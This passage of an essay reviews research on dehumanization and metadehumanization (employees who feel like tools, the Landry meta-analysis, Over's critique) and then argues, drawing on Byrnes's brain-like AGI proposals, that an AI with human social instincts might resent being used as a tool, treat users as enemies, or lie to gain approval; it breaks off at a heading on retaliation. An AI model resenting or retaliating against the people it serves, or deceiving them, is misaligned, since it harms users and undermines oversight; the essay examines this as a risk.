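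The feedback comes in blocks of 38 judgements. In the dehumanizing block, 32 of the 38 place the participant on the non-human side, and in the humanizing block 32 place her on the human side. In both blocks, half of the judgements are positive and half negative. Half the participants saw the humanizing block first and half the dehumanizing one, and everyone finished with another humanizing block. The averages for 324 people recruited online were:

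| | Before feedback | Humanizing block | Dehumanizing block | Final humanizing block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling dehumanized (1 to 7) | 2.69 | 2.95 | 3.69 | 2.89 |
| Negative emotions (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.54 |

The researchers compared the changes in raw points, but the two scales have different lengths. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the dehumanizing block and the first humanizing block differed by about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling dehumanized and 0.2 for negative emotions. The task therefore largely but not completely separates feeling dehumanized from negative emotions. Even after the dehumanizing block, the average participant did not quite agree that others saw her as less than human.

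The listed emotions were upset, hostile, ashamed, nervous and afraid. The list left out sadness and numbness, which Bastian and Haslam had linked to treatment that ignores someone's existence as a person, so the task may have affected participants' mood more than the scores show. The researchers reported only the total for the five emotions, so it is unclear whether hostility rose.

It is also unclear how much participants felt. Someone who has just read that 32 of 38 strangers took her for a computer may agree that "Other participants perceive me as an object" simply because that is what she read. Her answer would still count as metadehumanization, but she may hardly care. In a pretest, only two of 66 people thought the judgements were fake, although about a fifth had some doubts.

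Participants could not respond to the people who had judged them. A later version of the study could let them split a small payment with those people, which would test whether people want to punish others who saw them as machines.

### Employees who feel like tools

Organizational dehumanization is an employee's perception that her employer treats her as an object. It is the closest human parallel to being used as an instrument, so research on it is the most relevant evidence for AI systems that people treat as tools. *Organizational Culture, Justice, Dehumanization and Affective Commitment in French Employees* quotes a definition in which employees are "made to feel like a tool or instrument for the organization's ends". *Development and validation of a multidimensional organizational dehumanization scale* classes it as mainly mechanistic and links it to workplaces where employers hold far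 more power than employees and value them mainly for their usefulness.

Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire from Caesens and colleagues (2017), in which employees rate statements about how their organization treats them. The alcohol patients answered an adapted version, with items about being treated as an object or an "automata".

Believing that one is treated as an object at work differs from disliking one's job. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* distinguishes whether an employee is recognized as a person from whether she likes her work. A nurse may love her work and still believe that the hospital sees her as a replaceable part, while an overworked cook may want to leave a restaurant whose owner treats him with respect.

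Employees who feel dehumanized tend to be more exhausted, have more physical symptoms, be less satisfied with their work and do less beyond their formal duties, according to earlier studies summarized in *The Relationship Between Workplace Ostracism and Organizational Dehumanization*. The paper also quotes the argument that the experience is "likely to motivate the individual to dissociate from the organization".

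A survey of 654 employees in three rounds supports this argument. Employees who reported in the first round that they had seen a colleague being ostracized felt more dehumanized by the organization in the second. Those who felt more dehumanized reported more physical symptoms, less attachment to the organization and a stronger intention to quit in the third. Measuring these steps at different times gives stronger evidence than measuring them all at once, but a bad manager could still cause all of them. Employees who intend to quit may also stay because they can't find another job.

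There is also evidence of retaliation. *The relationship between organizational dehumanization and work engagement*, a study of nurses, cites research linking dehumanization at work with sabotage, theft and leaking trade secrets, and also with lateness and absence, which look more like withdrawal. Other research finds that employees who feel objectified report more aggression and burnout.

Employees who feel dehumanized may sabotage service for reasons other than revenge. Among hospitality workers who serve customers, researchers found that psychological well-being statistically explained the link between feeling dehumanized and sabotaging service. An exhausted waiter may treat customers badly because he has no patience left, without meaning to hurt the company.

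Other responses are harder to detect. *Impact of Organizational Dehumanization on Employee Knowledge Hiding* examines employees who withhold knowledge from colleagues. An employee who does this can harm her employer with little risk, because nobody can easily prove that she had the information. Since few people readily admit to theft or sabotage, surveys may underestimate how many dehumanized employees retaliate.

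### Which conditions favour retaliation

The situations differ in several ways at once:

| Situation | Target of the insult | Comparison | Power to hit back | Dependence on the source | Main response measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans reading about Russians | Group | Animal | Through their government | None | Slightly more dehumanization and hostility |
| Excluded Cyberball players | Individual | Closer to a machine | Only in their ratings | None | Lower view of the others and of themselves |
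| Alcohol patients | Individual, as a member of a stigmatized group | Animal and machine | Very little | High | Lower self-esteem, less search for support |
| People taken for a computer | Individual | Machine | None | None | Feeling dehumanized, slightly worse mood |
| Employees | Individual | Mostly machine | Mostly covert | High | Exhaustion, intention to quit, some sabotage |

An insult to a group probably leads to retaliation more often than an insult to an individual. Members can agree that the insult is unjust and act together, and for most it reflects little on their personal worth. But this may depend on whether they are proud of the group. The alcohol patients also belonged to a despised group, and some shared society's low opinion of it. Latinos and Muslims in the United States had little power, but those who felt more dehumanized were more supportive of violent collective action.

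The type of comparison may matter less. Most evidence of hostility comes from comparisons with animals, but most of those studies also involved insults to groups, so either the comparison or the group insult could explain the results. The alcohol patients hardly distinguished animal from machine comparisons, since their answers to the two sets of items correlated at .93. Employees did distinguish them in three surveys by Brison, Lagios and colleagues, reported in *Working Like a Machine or a Beast*, where the two forms related differently to job satisfaction, intention to quit and job performance. People who feel like tools may therefore not react as people who feel like animals do.

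Open retaliation is risky for people who depend on those who dehumanize them. *Everyday dehumanization* draws on interviews with Black domestic workers in the South African city of Pietermaritzburg and their families about the workers' Indian employers. The workers' humiliation came from daily contact with these employers. A worker who answered back could lose her wages, whereas an American who votes for sanctions on Russia risks almost nothing. People in the worker's position will probably hide their anger, resist covertly, or leave when they can.

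The studies suggest that people are most likely to retaliate when an outsider they do not need insults a group they are proud of, and when they can respond easily. They seem more likely to withdraw when the insult is personal, when they partly believe it, and when they depend on whoever insults them. This conclusion is tentative because none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time. The difference may also come partly from the questions used, since the clinical studies did not cover the wish to harm anyone, and the conflict surveys did not cover whether respondents thought less of themselves.

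Experiments provide the strongest evidence, showing that people think less of themselves after being excluded. The evidence that they withdraw is mostly correlational. Workplace studies have found both withdrawal and retaliation, and the same employee may do both, since someone who plans to quit has less to lose by stealing or leaking secrets before leaving.

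## Whether the measures capture dehumanization or only dislike

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who rate another group as less than fully human on the Ascent slider, or who agree that another group sees theirs as "subhuman". They may believe this literally, or they may be choosing the harshest insult the questionnaire offers. A woman who calls her cheating husband a pig does not think he is a pig. If Ascent ratings are insults of this kind, they measure hatred, and reciprocal dehumanization is just reciprocal hatred.

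### Insults that only fit human beings

Over's *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* makes the fullest case for this reading, drawing on the psychologist Paul Bloom, the philosopher Kate Manne and Johannes Lang, who has written about violence in the Nazi camps. Psychologists often cite propaganda as proof of dehumanization, but Over points out that the same propaganda also describes its victims in terms that make sense only for people. In a 1939 text, the Nazi Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and beggars. Manne observes that it makes no sense to keep reminding a rat that it is a rat, and Bloom concludes that the insult gets its power from the difference between the person and the animal.

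Cruelty raises the same problem. Torturers have forced prisoners to simulate sex acts and to watch other prisoners die, and mobs have killed people in public to frighten others. People kill rats but don't try to humiliate them, because a rat cannot feel disgraced. *Who Do We Think We Are?* (The Hedgehog Review, 2021) reports that Manne also thinks the theory overestimates how much recognizing people as human leads us to treat them decently.

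In five experiments, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, found that dehumanizing victims increased support for harming them for gain, as a robber does, but not for harming them because they seemed to deserve it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, they explain that people who want a victim to suffer for what he did must see him as able to think and feel. FORRT's register of repeated studies lists one replication of the 2017 paper, from 2024, as successful.

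Over's own explanation is that animal names are efficient insults. "Louse" suggests in one word that a group is dirty, low in status, threatening and all alike. Calling a people dolphins would be odd but not very offensive, although dolphins are no more human than rats. Propagandists called the Tutsis of Rwanda snakes, while the American revolutionaries chose a rattlesnake to represent themselves. Enock and Over (2023) take up the same account in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*. People who hear a group described with such slurs attribute undesirable but human traits to it, such as corruption and arrogance.

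These arguments show that hatred can explain much, but not necessarily all, of what looks like dehumanization. A pamphlet that mixes "parasite" with "thief" is weak evidence of what its readers came to believe, and Over accepts that some perpetrators may see their victims as less than human. She reasonably suspects that defenders of the theory have chosen examples that suit them, but she also picked her counterexamples by hand. To reduce this selectivity, her paper *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* proposes that researchers set their coding rules in advance, then count both animal comparisons and insults that apply only to humans in sources such as Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio broadcasts.

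### What would remain of the reciprocal model

If the critics are right, the 2016 chain survives with two of its links renamed:

> belief that they despise us → threat to our identity → desire to reciprocate → hatred of them → support for aggression against them

If the measures captured only dislike, the correlations in the surveys would still hold, and so would the effects of the invented and corrected reports. The early steps might even be easier to understand. Over notes that speakers also use animal names to humiliate and threaten people, so a target who hears "vermin" has reason to feel threatened whether or not the speaker means it literally.

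But the explanation of how people come to support violence would change. In the original model, seeing Russians as less than human weakens the restraint that normally keeps people from harming others. In the critics' version, an American who has been insulted wants Russians punished and wants them to know why. There would also be no reason to expect a report of being dehumanized to have effects that an equally insulting report of being hated would not. Peace programmes would then have less reason to persuade each side that the other sees it as human, and more reason to address grievances. Over warns that asking people to reflect on an enemy's humanity could backfire if it leads them to think about the enemy's supposed spite and cunning.

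### Degrees of humanity

Defenders of the theory reply that Over attacks a cruder claim than the one they make. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call her target "an unrecognizable straw man". Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, find her points "well-taken" but her challenges exaggerated. As psychologists usually define dehumanization, it can mean denying people some human qualities while granting them others. Kteily and Landry argue that perpetrators may recognize that their victims can plot and suffer, yet still see them as less than fully human. On this view, committed Nazis knew that Jews were biologically *Homo sapiens* but denied that they had the moral qualities of a "true" human being.

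Kteily and Landry also think that dehumanization can feed moral anger. An ordinary criminal might reform, but someone who seems depraved by nature will always seem a threat, and killing him can then look like a duty. This explains the wish to exterminate better than the wish to humiliate. To explain humiliation, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith now argues that perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this makes the victims seem uncanny and horrifying. Harriet Over objects that cartoon animals are also part human and part animal, yet people don't find them horrifying.

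Her deeper complaint is that the theory has become hard to refute. If people can dehumanize a victim while still seeing any number of human qualities in him, then neither calling him a thief nor humiliating him counts against the claim that he is dehumanized. Researchers can meet this objection only by finding something that dehumanization ratings predict and hatred does not. The dispute is also partly about definitions. *Reply to Fincher et al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018) defends a narrow one, the failure to see another person's thoughts and feelings. The Ascent scale measures something broader, so their results may not apply to it.

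### A meta-analysis of 120 studies

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) tested whether dehumanization predicts support for violence after accounting for dislike. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* reports a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, followed by seven surveys and an experiment. Landry also led the Russian and partisan experiments described earlier, but this work is new.

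The meta-analysis covers 120 studies from 88 records (papers or data sets), with 128,022 participants. A study qualified if it measured support for physical violence along with dehumanization, dislike or both. The average correlations were:

| Pair of measures | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dehumanization and support for violence | .35 | .31 to .38 |
| Dislike and support for violence | .16 | .10 to .21 |
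| Dehumanization and dislike | .40 | .36 to .44 |

To separate the two attitudes, a regression asks how much support for violence rises with dehumanization among people who dislike the target equally. With two predictors, this can be worked out from the three correlations:

> dehumanization: (.35 − .16 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .34
>
> dislike: (.16 − .35 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .02

Landry and colleagues pooled the correlations in a slightly different way and obtained coefficients of .30 for dehumanization (interval .21 to .42) and .04 for dislike (−.09 to .15). At the same level of dislike, people who dehumanize a group one standard deviation more support violence against it 0.30 standard deviations more, while dislike adds almost nothing to the prediction. The coefficient for dehumanization stayed between .25 and .34 when they adjusted in turn for aggressive personality, "dark" traits such as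 psychopathy, support for hierarchy, authoritarianism and conservatism.

The result for dislike depends heavily on how researchers measured it. In 63 percent of cases, they asked only about general negative feeling, typically how cold or warm people felt. General negative feeling correlated at .09 with support for violence, compared with .25 for strong emotions such as anger and .33 for prejudiced attitudes. Critics think an Ascent rating expresses hatred, which ratings of warmth or coldness may not capture.

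Replacing .16 with .33 in the calculation gives .26 for dehumanization and .23 for dislike. If hatred also overlaps more with dehumanization than coldness does, say at .60, the figures become .24 and .19. These rough estimates suggest that better measures of dislike would restore a good deal of its predictive power, while dehumanization would keep most of its own.

Dehumanization was more strongly associated with support for severe harm and killing than with support for minor harm, which would fit Kelman's and Bandura's idea that dehumanization removes restraints on extreme violence.

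| Kind of violence | Correlation with dehumanization | Correlation with dislike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor, such as hitting | .13 | .22 |
| Severe, such as torture | .35 | .29 |
| Killing | .37 | .13 |

But the differences between the rows are not statistically significant for either attitude (p = .21 and p = .24), so the pattern may be due to chance.

### Where the studies came from

About 97 percent of the correlations came from the United States, Britain and Germany, and one large data set supplied several thousand of them. Landry and colleagues repeated the analysis without that data set and reached the same conclusions.

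Their own team had produced 41 of the 88 records, most of them unpublished. Including unpublished work guards against journals' preference for striking results, and the findings held when the team left its unpublished data out. But a team that designs its studies similarly may repeat the same mistakes. The team had also planned that nobody would rate the quality of their own studies. The *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* records that Landry did so anyway. Two assistants rated the studies on six of the nine criteria and agreed with him 97 percent of the time, but he alone rated them on the other three.

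A study needed to measure only one of the two attitudes, so the .35 and the .16 come partly from different studies, with different targets and different questions about violence. These differences could explain some of the gap. The team's new surveys measured both attitudes in the same people, so their comparison is safer.

### Seven surveys in four conflicts

Between October 2023 and March 2024, Landry and colleagues surveyed 3,773 people. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other during their war. Jewish Israelis and members of the Palestinian diaspora rated each other about a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, while Israel was bombing Gaza. Indian Hindus and Muslims rated each other, and Americans rated Islamic terrorists, Russian soldiers and paedophiles.

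This time the researchers measured dislike in the forms critics had in mind. They asked about cold feelings, contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and about how immoral and stupid the group seemed. In the two wars they also asked how many bad traits the group had and how distant and incomprehensible it was. Respondents then answered questions about extreme violence, such as whether "We should execute captured [enemy] soldiers" or, for Israelis and Palestinians, whether to kill the entire other group.

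The table shows the simple correlation between dehumanization and support for violence, then the coefficient after adjusting for all the measures of dislike and, where available, personality and demographics.

| Sample | People | Correlation | Adjusted coefficient (95 percent interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans | 396 | .64 | .36 (.30 to .41) |
| Russians | 548 | .48 | .25 (.16 to .34) |
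| Ukrainians | 534 | .47 | .40 (.29 to .50) |
| Israelis | 900 | .61 | .31 (.24 to .39) |
| Palestinians | 426 | .54 | .35 (.24 to .45) |
| Indian Hindus | 484 | .46 | .14 (.03 to .26) |
| Indian Muslims | 485 | .55 | .25 (.14 to .37) |

Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample. It was a significantly stronger predictor than the measure it was compared with in 69 percent of comparisons, and it was never significantly weaker. This is the best evidence against the claim that Ascent ratings measure only hatred, because respondents could express hatred on several other measures.

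Adjusting for dislike and the other attitudes still removed a good part of the association. Among Hindus, the coefficient is less than a third of the correlation, so most of the association was shared with those attitudes. Landry and colleagues suggest that the caste system may explain the weaker result for Hindus, but they did not test this.

Unusually many people also dropped out of or were excluded from two of the samples. The researchers kept 426 of the 2,437 Palestinians and 485 of the 2,823 Indian Muslims they recruited. Those who remained may differ from the rest, so a strong association among them is informative but doesn't measure opinion among Palestinians or Indian Muslims in general. As in the earlier surveys, each person answered only once, so the results cannot show which attitude came first.

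### Asking people whether they meant it

Landry and colleagues also put the critics' question to the respondents. Anyone who had rated a group at 70 or lower out of 100 saw the rating again and had to say whether it expressed some other attitude towards people they considered fully human, or a belief that the group was "in some sense" "truly less than human". Because of a programming error, the Palestinian respondents never saw this question.

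| Sample | Rated the group at 70 or lower | Of these, meant it literally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans | 55% | 58% |
| Russians | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis | 38% | 54% |
| Indian Hindus | 20% | 56% |
| Indian Muslims | 13% | 56% |
| All six | 35% | 59% |

Multiplying the two figures in the last row shows that about a fifth of all respondents said they literally believed the group was less than human. The share was nearly half among Ukrainians, whose country Russia had invaded. Literal and metaphorical answers were closer to balanced elsewhere, and under the strict standard the researchers had set for testing several samples, the difference was significant only among Ukrainians. If people's accounts of what they meant are reliable, the critics were right about roughly two in five of the low ratings.

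Choosing the literal answer may not show a literal belief. "In some sense" is a loose phrase, and a Ukrainian who thinks that Russian soldiers have lost their moral sense might choose that answer without doubting that they are people. Respondents had also just endorsed or rejected killing, and some may have wanted to sound consistent. Others may have held the literal belief but been ashamed to admit it.

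The distinction between literal and metaphorical answers has some predictive value, whatever it measures. Among people with the same Ascent rating and the same level of dislike, those who chose the literal answer supported violence 0.41 points more on a 7-point scale than those who chose the metaphorical one (interval 0.24 to 0.59). When asked for reasons, they more often described the group as depraved by nature and used more words about impurity. Many called it evil, or said that it lacked self-restraint, reason or feeling. This fits the defenders' idea that people lose their full human standing for moral reasons. Over could answer that we attribute evil to human beings, not to animals such as cockroaches.

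### An experiment on Russian soldiers

Landry and colleagues tested for a causal effect by trying to reduce dehumanization, which avoids teaching people to dehumanize anyone. Of 753 Americans, 341 read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance and regretted the invasion, then watched videos of soldiers who spoke of guilt and disgust at their orders. The other 412 read and watched nothing.

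Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less (d = 0.48) and were less supportive of Ukrainian war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners (d = 0.40, or 0.59 points on a 7-point scale). They also disliked the soldiers less on every measure. In a mediation analysis that included all the measures, the indirect effect through dehumanization was −0.24, out of a total effect of −0.33. This indirect effect was significantly stronger than the one through each form of dislike.

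In a further analysis, the researchers checked which questions people tended to answer alike. The dehumanization items formed one cluster; cold feelings, strong emotions and judgements of immorality formed a second; and judgements of stupidity formed a third. So people answer the dehumanization questions differently from those about hatred, but this does not settle what they mean by their answers, because items that all contain the word "human" would tend to cluster anyway.

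The article and videos reduced support for war crimes, but the experiment doesn't isolate dehumanization as the reason. They changed several attitudes at once, and the researchers could only separate these statistically. That separation is delicate. With the other attitudes held constant, warmer feelings appeared to increase support for war crimes, which can happen when measures overlap a great deal. The material also showed soldiers who refused to fight or felt remorse, which gave viewers a moral reason not to punish them. Judgements of immorality did not account for a significant part of the effect, which counts against this explanation, but those judgements also overlapped with the other attitudes.

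Like the earlier studies, these measure support for violence rather than violence itself. Landry and colleagues suggest using archival records to study violent acts.

### Evidence that does not rely on words

People may use "less than human" as an insult, and one solution is a measure that doesn't rely on words. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reviews work of this kind. In four studies, researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they watched a stream of human faces in which a doll-like face occasionally appeared. The brain has a characteristic response to rare items, which is larger the more the item stands out. In almost all the studies, the doll-like faces stood out less among faces from another group than among faces from the participants' own group.

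Vaes and colleagues take this as a sign that people process members of other groups a little more like objects. Participants can't have been insulting the other group, since nobody asked for their opinions, but paying less attention to unfamiliar faces might produce a similar result. Processing people this way is also very different from supporting war crimes against them.

Two studies of children aged 3 to 6, published by Zhou and Hare in 2026, are useful evidence on whether ratings of humanness measure more than dislike. The researchers assigned the children to arbitrary groups. Children liked the other group less than their own even before they could understand that someone else may hold a false belief, but only those with some of this understanding also rated the other group as less human. If the ratings only expressed dislike, the two responses should have appeared together. The children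 who couldn't yet reason about beliefs may instead have found the picture task harder to understand, although the pattern remained after adjustment for age.

The review concedes that Over identified a weakness in questionnaires that ask about traits. Enock and colleagues found no dehumanization of other groups once they included unpleasant human traits, such as those Over had listed, alongside the pleasant ones. In 2023, Vaes repeated part of their work and also asked each participant how human each trait was. He found that people still saw the more human traits as less typical of the other group, even after accounting for prejudice.

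The measures' defenders disagree about what dehumanization is. Vaes and colleagues tie it to attributing less of a mind to someone, while Landry and colleagues treat that as a separate, subtler phenomenon and blame the confusion between the two for much of the dispute. They also disagree about whether it matters if people mean their ratings literally. Vaes and colleagues compare dehumanization to a stereotype, which affects its target whether or not it is true. The comparison is reasonable as an account of the effect on the target, but if a metaphorical rating only expresses hatred, Vaes and colleagues have conceded the critics' main point.

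### What follows for metadehumanization

Landry and colleagues did not measure metadehumanization in their surveys or experiment, and their meta-analysis did not collect correlations with it. Their results concern the end of the 2016 chain, the link between dehumanizing a group and supporting violence against it. That link now has much better support than it had in 2016. The link between feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing in return has not gained any, and it was already the weaker of the two. In the 2020 survey about Russia it was about .13 after adjustment. Combining it with the meta-analytic coefficient gives

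> .13 × .30 ≈ .04

so someone who feels one standard deviation more dehumanized would support violence only about 0.04 standard deviations more by this route. A stronger final link does not make much difference when the one before it is weak.

The measures also capture little of the dehumanization that involves being treated as a tool. Only 5 percent of the correlations between dehumanization and violence in the meta-analysis were based on traits such as "mechanical and cold, like robots", and nearly three quarters were based on the Ascent scale, alone or combined with animal traits.

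The critics' objection also applies to metadehumanization. The 2020 survey used a question about whether Russians feel cold toward Americans to separate the belief that Russians see Americans as subhuman from the belief that Russians dislike them. Landry and colleagues have since shown that cold feelings are a poor stand-in for hatred. The apparent effect of feeling dehumanized may therefore include the effect of feeling hated or despised, which the survey did not measure directly. Researchers could fix this by asking people whether the other side feels contempt, disgust and hatred for them, then checking whether the "subhuman" items still predict anything.

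Researchers could also ask respondents whether they think the other side means its dehumanizing language literally. A Ukrainian who hears Russian soldiers call his people animals might think the soldiers are speaking in anger, which could fade after a ceasefire, or that they believe it, which would make surrender dangerous. If metadehumanization is more than the belief that one is hated, respondents who think the enemy means it literally should be less willing to surrender or accept a truce than respondents who feel equally hated but don't think so.

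## The argument that an AI with human social instincts could respond in kind

People resent contempt partly because they are born caring what others think of them. Some AI researchers have proposed building similar instincts into future systems because they also help make people kind. If people treated such a system as a mere tool, it might respond as humans do when they believe others see them as less than human. Neither these researchers nor the psychologists who study metadehumanization appear to have connected the two subjects, so this argument combines their separate work.

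### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Brain-like AGI would have learning and motivation mechanisms like those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, has written about brain-like AGI since 2022. He assumes that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and now has to decide what should motivate the machine.

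In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds genetically specified drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this account and compares the learning system to a neural network whose goals the steering system sets.

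The innate drives correspond to the reward function in reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to do more of whatever earns it a numerical reward. Evolution produced the human reward function, but programmers would write the one for a brain-like AGI and could put anything they liked in it. Byrnes thinks choosing the reward function is by far their best opportunity to influence the system's motivations.

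Developers could try to give an AGI a particular goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. Or they could give it edited versions of the drives from which human morality develops. Byrnes calls this the "social-instinct" path. Developers would then rely on the process that forms the AGI's goals, without knowing exactly what those goals will be. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about this path because humans show that such drives can produce decent behaviour, whereas there is no natural example of an AGI whose goals someone chose.

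### The instincts Byrnes would copy

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward. Which one a person feels depends on whether she sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
| --- | --- | --- |
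| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

Byrnes would give an AGI the two rewards that apply to friends, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because a system that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and drug them. He expects Approval Reward to counteract this, since in humans it leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to follow social norms.

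He would leave out the two rewards for enemies, most simply by fixing the AGI's setting permanently at "friend". He argues that an AGI without spite could still oppose bullies, because it would feel for their victims. But the circuit works partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, and leaving out a major human emotion might disrupt that. So he allows that an AGI might need spite, at a very low level or only during training.

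In his favourite version of the plan, an AGI takes pride in honesty, works out what to do about the dangers of advanced AI, and tells people its conclusions even when they are unwelcome. He says he expects this plan to fail and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse. Other researchers find the general direction promising. *Endogenous Alignment*, for example, endorses his recent work and argues that parents can teach children to say "please" and not to hit only because children have instincts that make them teachable.

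The neuroscience is speculative. In the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that the neurons he thinks represent friend and enemy are "not yet known to science". One reader suggested testing the idea by recording people's facial muscles while prompts led them to admire and condemn the same person in quick succession. Byrnes doubted that the experiment would settle anything, since he could easily explain either result. The theory therefore cannot yet firmly predict how an AGI would react to contempt.

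### How a friend becomes an enemy

The most important part of this account for the argument about retaliation is what moves someone from friend to enemy. In Byrnes's example, two sisters' parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi. Beth makes Alice's evening worse just by arguing for sushi, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy", and Alice may become angry and want to punish her. Byrnes says he has not worked out this mechanism in detail.

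He imagines two groups of neurons that suppress each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do, so a person's behaviour could change sharply once the balance tips. The balance can also tip back quickly. Someone who thinks of Genghis Khan's massacres and then of his talent for leadership may see him as an enemy and then as a friend within a second or two.

Byrnes also thinks people learn to classify others by how much they seem to care. If Alice deals with a suffering man in a relaxed, businesslike way and then leaves, onlookers who care about him will tend to see her as an enemy, even though she did him no harm. Many people would treat an AGI in much the same way, asking for something, taking the answer and leaving. An AGI that had learned this habit from humans and had troubles of its own might come to see its users as enemies, even if none of them had insulted it.

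Both routes to hostility differ from the 2016 model, in which people turn against a group because it threatens their own group's worth. In Byrnes's account, hostility can arise simply because someone makes life worse or fails to help.

### The argument in five premises

The version of the argument closest to the human research is this:

The argument assumes that the AGI cares how humans regard it, sees itself as one of a group that humans look down on, and takes being used as a tool as a denial of the standing it deserves. It also assumes that this makes the AGI want to respond in kind, and that nothing else in its motives prevents it from doing so.

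The argument depends on all five premises being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. For illustration, if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17 percent chance of being true. Even if the argument fails, an AGI could become hostile for other reasons.

### Caring how humans regard it

This is the best-supported premise, because designers who followed Byrnes's plan would deliberately build in the concern. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) explains that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, and makes each want the other to like them. The premise draws on the studies in which people responded to what they believed another group thought of them, though the average response to contempt was small.

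People can feel a social reward when the other person is absent. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels the reward then, just from thinking. An AGI could react in the same way to things it read. Byrnes would let his AGI read every book and website, so it would find out what people say about AI systems.

An AI with human social instincts might not care about everyone's opinion. One reader objected to Byrnes that people do not care whether birds approve of their lunch, and that an AGI might care as little about us. In Byrnes's account, sympathy and the wish for approval are both weaker towards people who seem unimportant. An AGI that found humans as unimportant as birds would be neither hurt by human contempt nor kind to humans. The risk of hurt feelings therefore arises mainly in systems that care enough about people for the instincts to be useful.

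Designers may also be able to influence whose approval the AGI wants. If it cared mostly about a few engineers who treated it well, insults from the public might matter little to it. But Byrnes worries that an AGI that wanted particular people's approval would learn to please them by whatever means worked, including lying.

### Seeing itself as one of a group

The 2016 theory applies to people who identify with a group. An AGI could identify with other AI systems, copies of itself, the company that made it, or humanity in general. The four rewards don't determine which of these it would identify with, since they concern how one individual feels about another.

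Human social drives could lead an AGI to turn against humans as a group. Byrnes suggests that people tend to see someone as a friend or an enemy depending on whether that person resembles people who have made their lives better or worse. An AGI that had dealt with many abusive users could come to dislike everyone who wrote to it in the same style. But this would not make it proud of being an AI or make it take offence on behalf of other AI systems.

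The AI's loyalties would probably have to come from what it learned. Byrnes argues that experience matters as well as instincts, since people who grow up in different cultures end up with very different ideas of a good life. An AGI that had read many stories about robots rebelling against their owners would already know of a group that included it and a grievance that group could hold. Whether it would adopt them is an open question. Byrnes also leans towards tuning an AGI's social drives to respond to people and not to animals. An AGI tuned this way might not feel close to other AI systems.

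If this premise is false, the studies of individuals are the better guide to how an AGI would respond. An AGI that took the insult personally might think less of itself and withdraw.

### Taking use as an insult

An employee who feels treated as a tool believes that she is more than a tool and that her employer ought to know it. The argument borrows findings on mechanistic dehumanization and on employees who feel like equipment, and both depend on this belief. A machine might not have this belief, and a company that calls its software a tool may be describing it accurately.

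An AI's answers to the usual questionnaire would be hard to interpret. An AI that agreed with the statement "Humans see AI systems as subhuman" might only be reporting that it is not human and that people know this. Its agreement would indicate a grievance only if it also believed that it deserved more regard than it received. To find out, researchers would have to ask what treatment it thinks it is owed.

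Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be conscious even if its designers tried to prevent it. If he is right, it would have feelings, and calling it a mere tool would deny them. He also expects a movement demanding that AGIs have rights, pride and the willingness to stand up for themselves. If the movement succeeded, systems that had never minded being tools could be redesigned or persuaded to resent being tools.

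Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, objects that humans evolved to rage at low status because they lived in tribes. An AI would respond the same way only if someone programmed it to, and no programmer would set out to make "sullen teenager AIs". This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every intelligent system would resent its position. It works less well against Byrnes's proposal, in which programmers deliberately install a human drive that could bring the resentment with it.

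What the AGI took pride in would also affect what it found insulting. Byrnes describes a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, either because people he admires value wine or because he loves the taste and comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm. Either process might lead an AGI to take pride in being useful. It would then take being used as a compliment and feel slighted when people left it idle or ignored its work. An AGI proud of its honesty might be hurt by accusations of lying but not by being called a tool.

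Byrnes's description of himself suggests that such pride can also protect against contempt. He says he hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even one the other person would not mind, but is hardly bothered when someone thinks less of him for disagreeing if he is confident he is right. An AGI with his temperament might not care much about its rank. But he is one person describing his own motives, and he says he may not be typical.

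### From offence to retaliation

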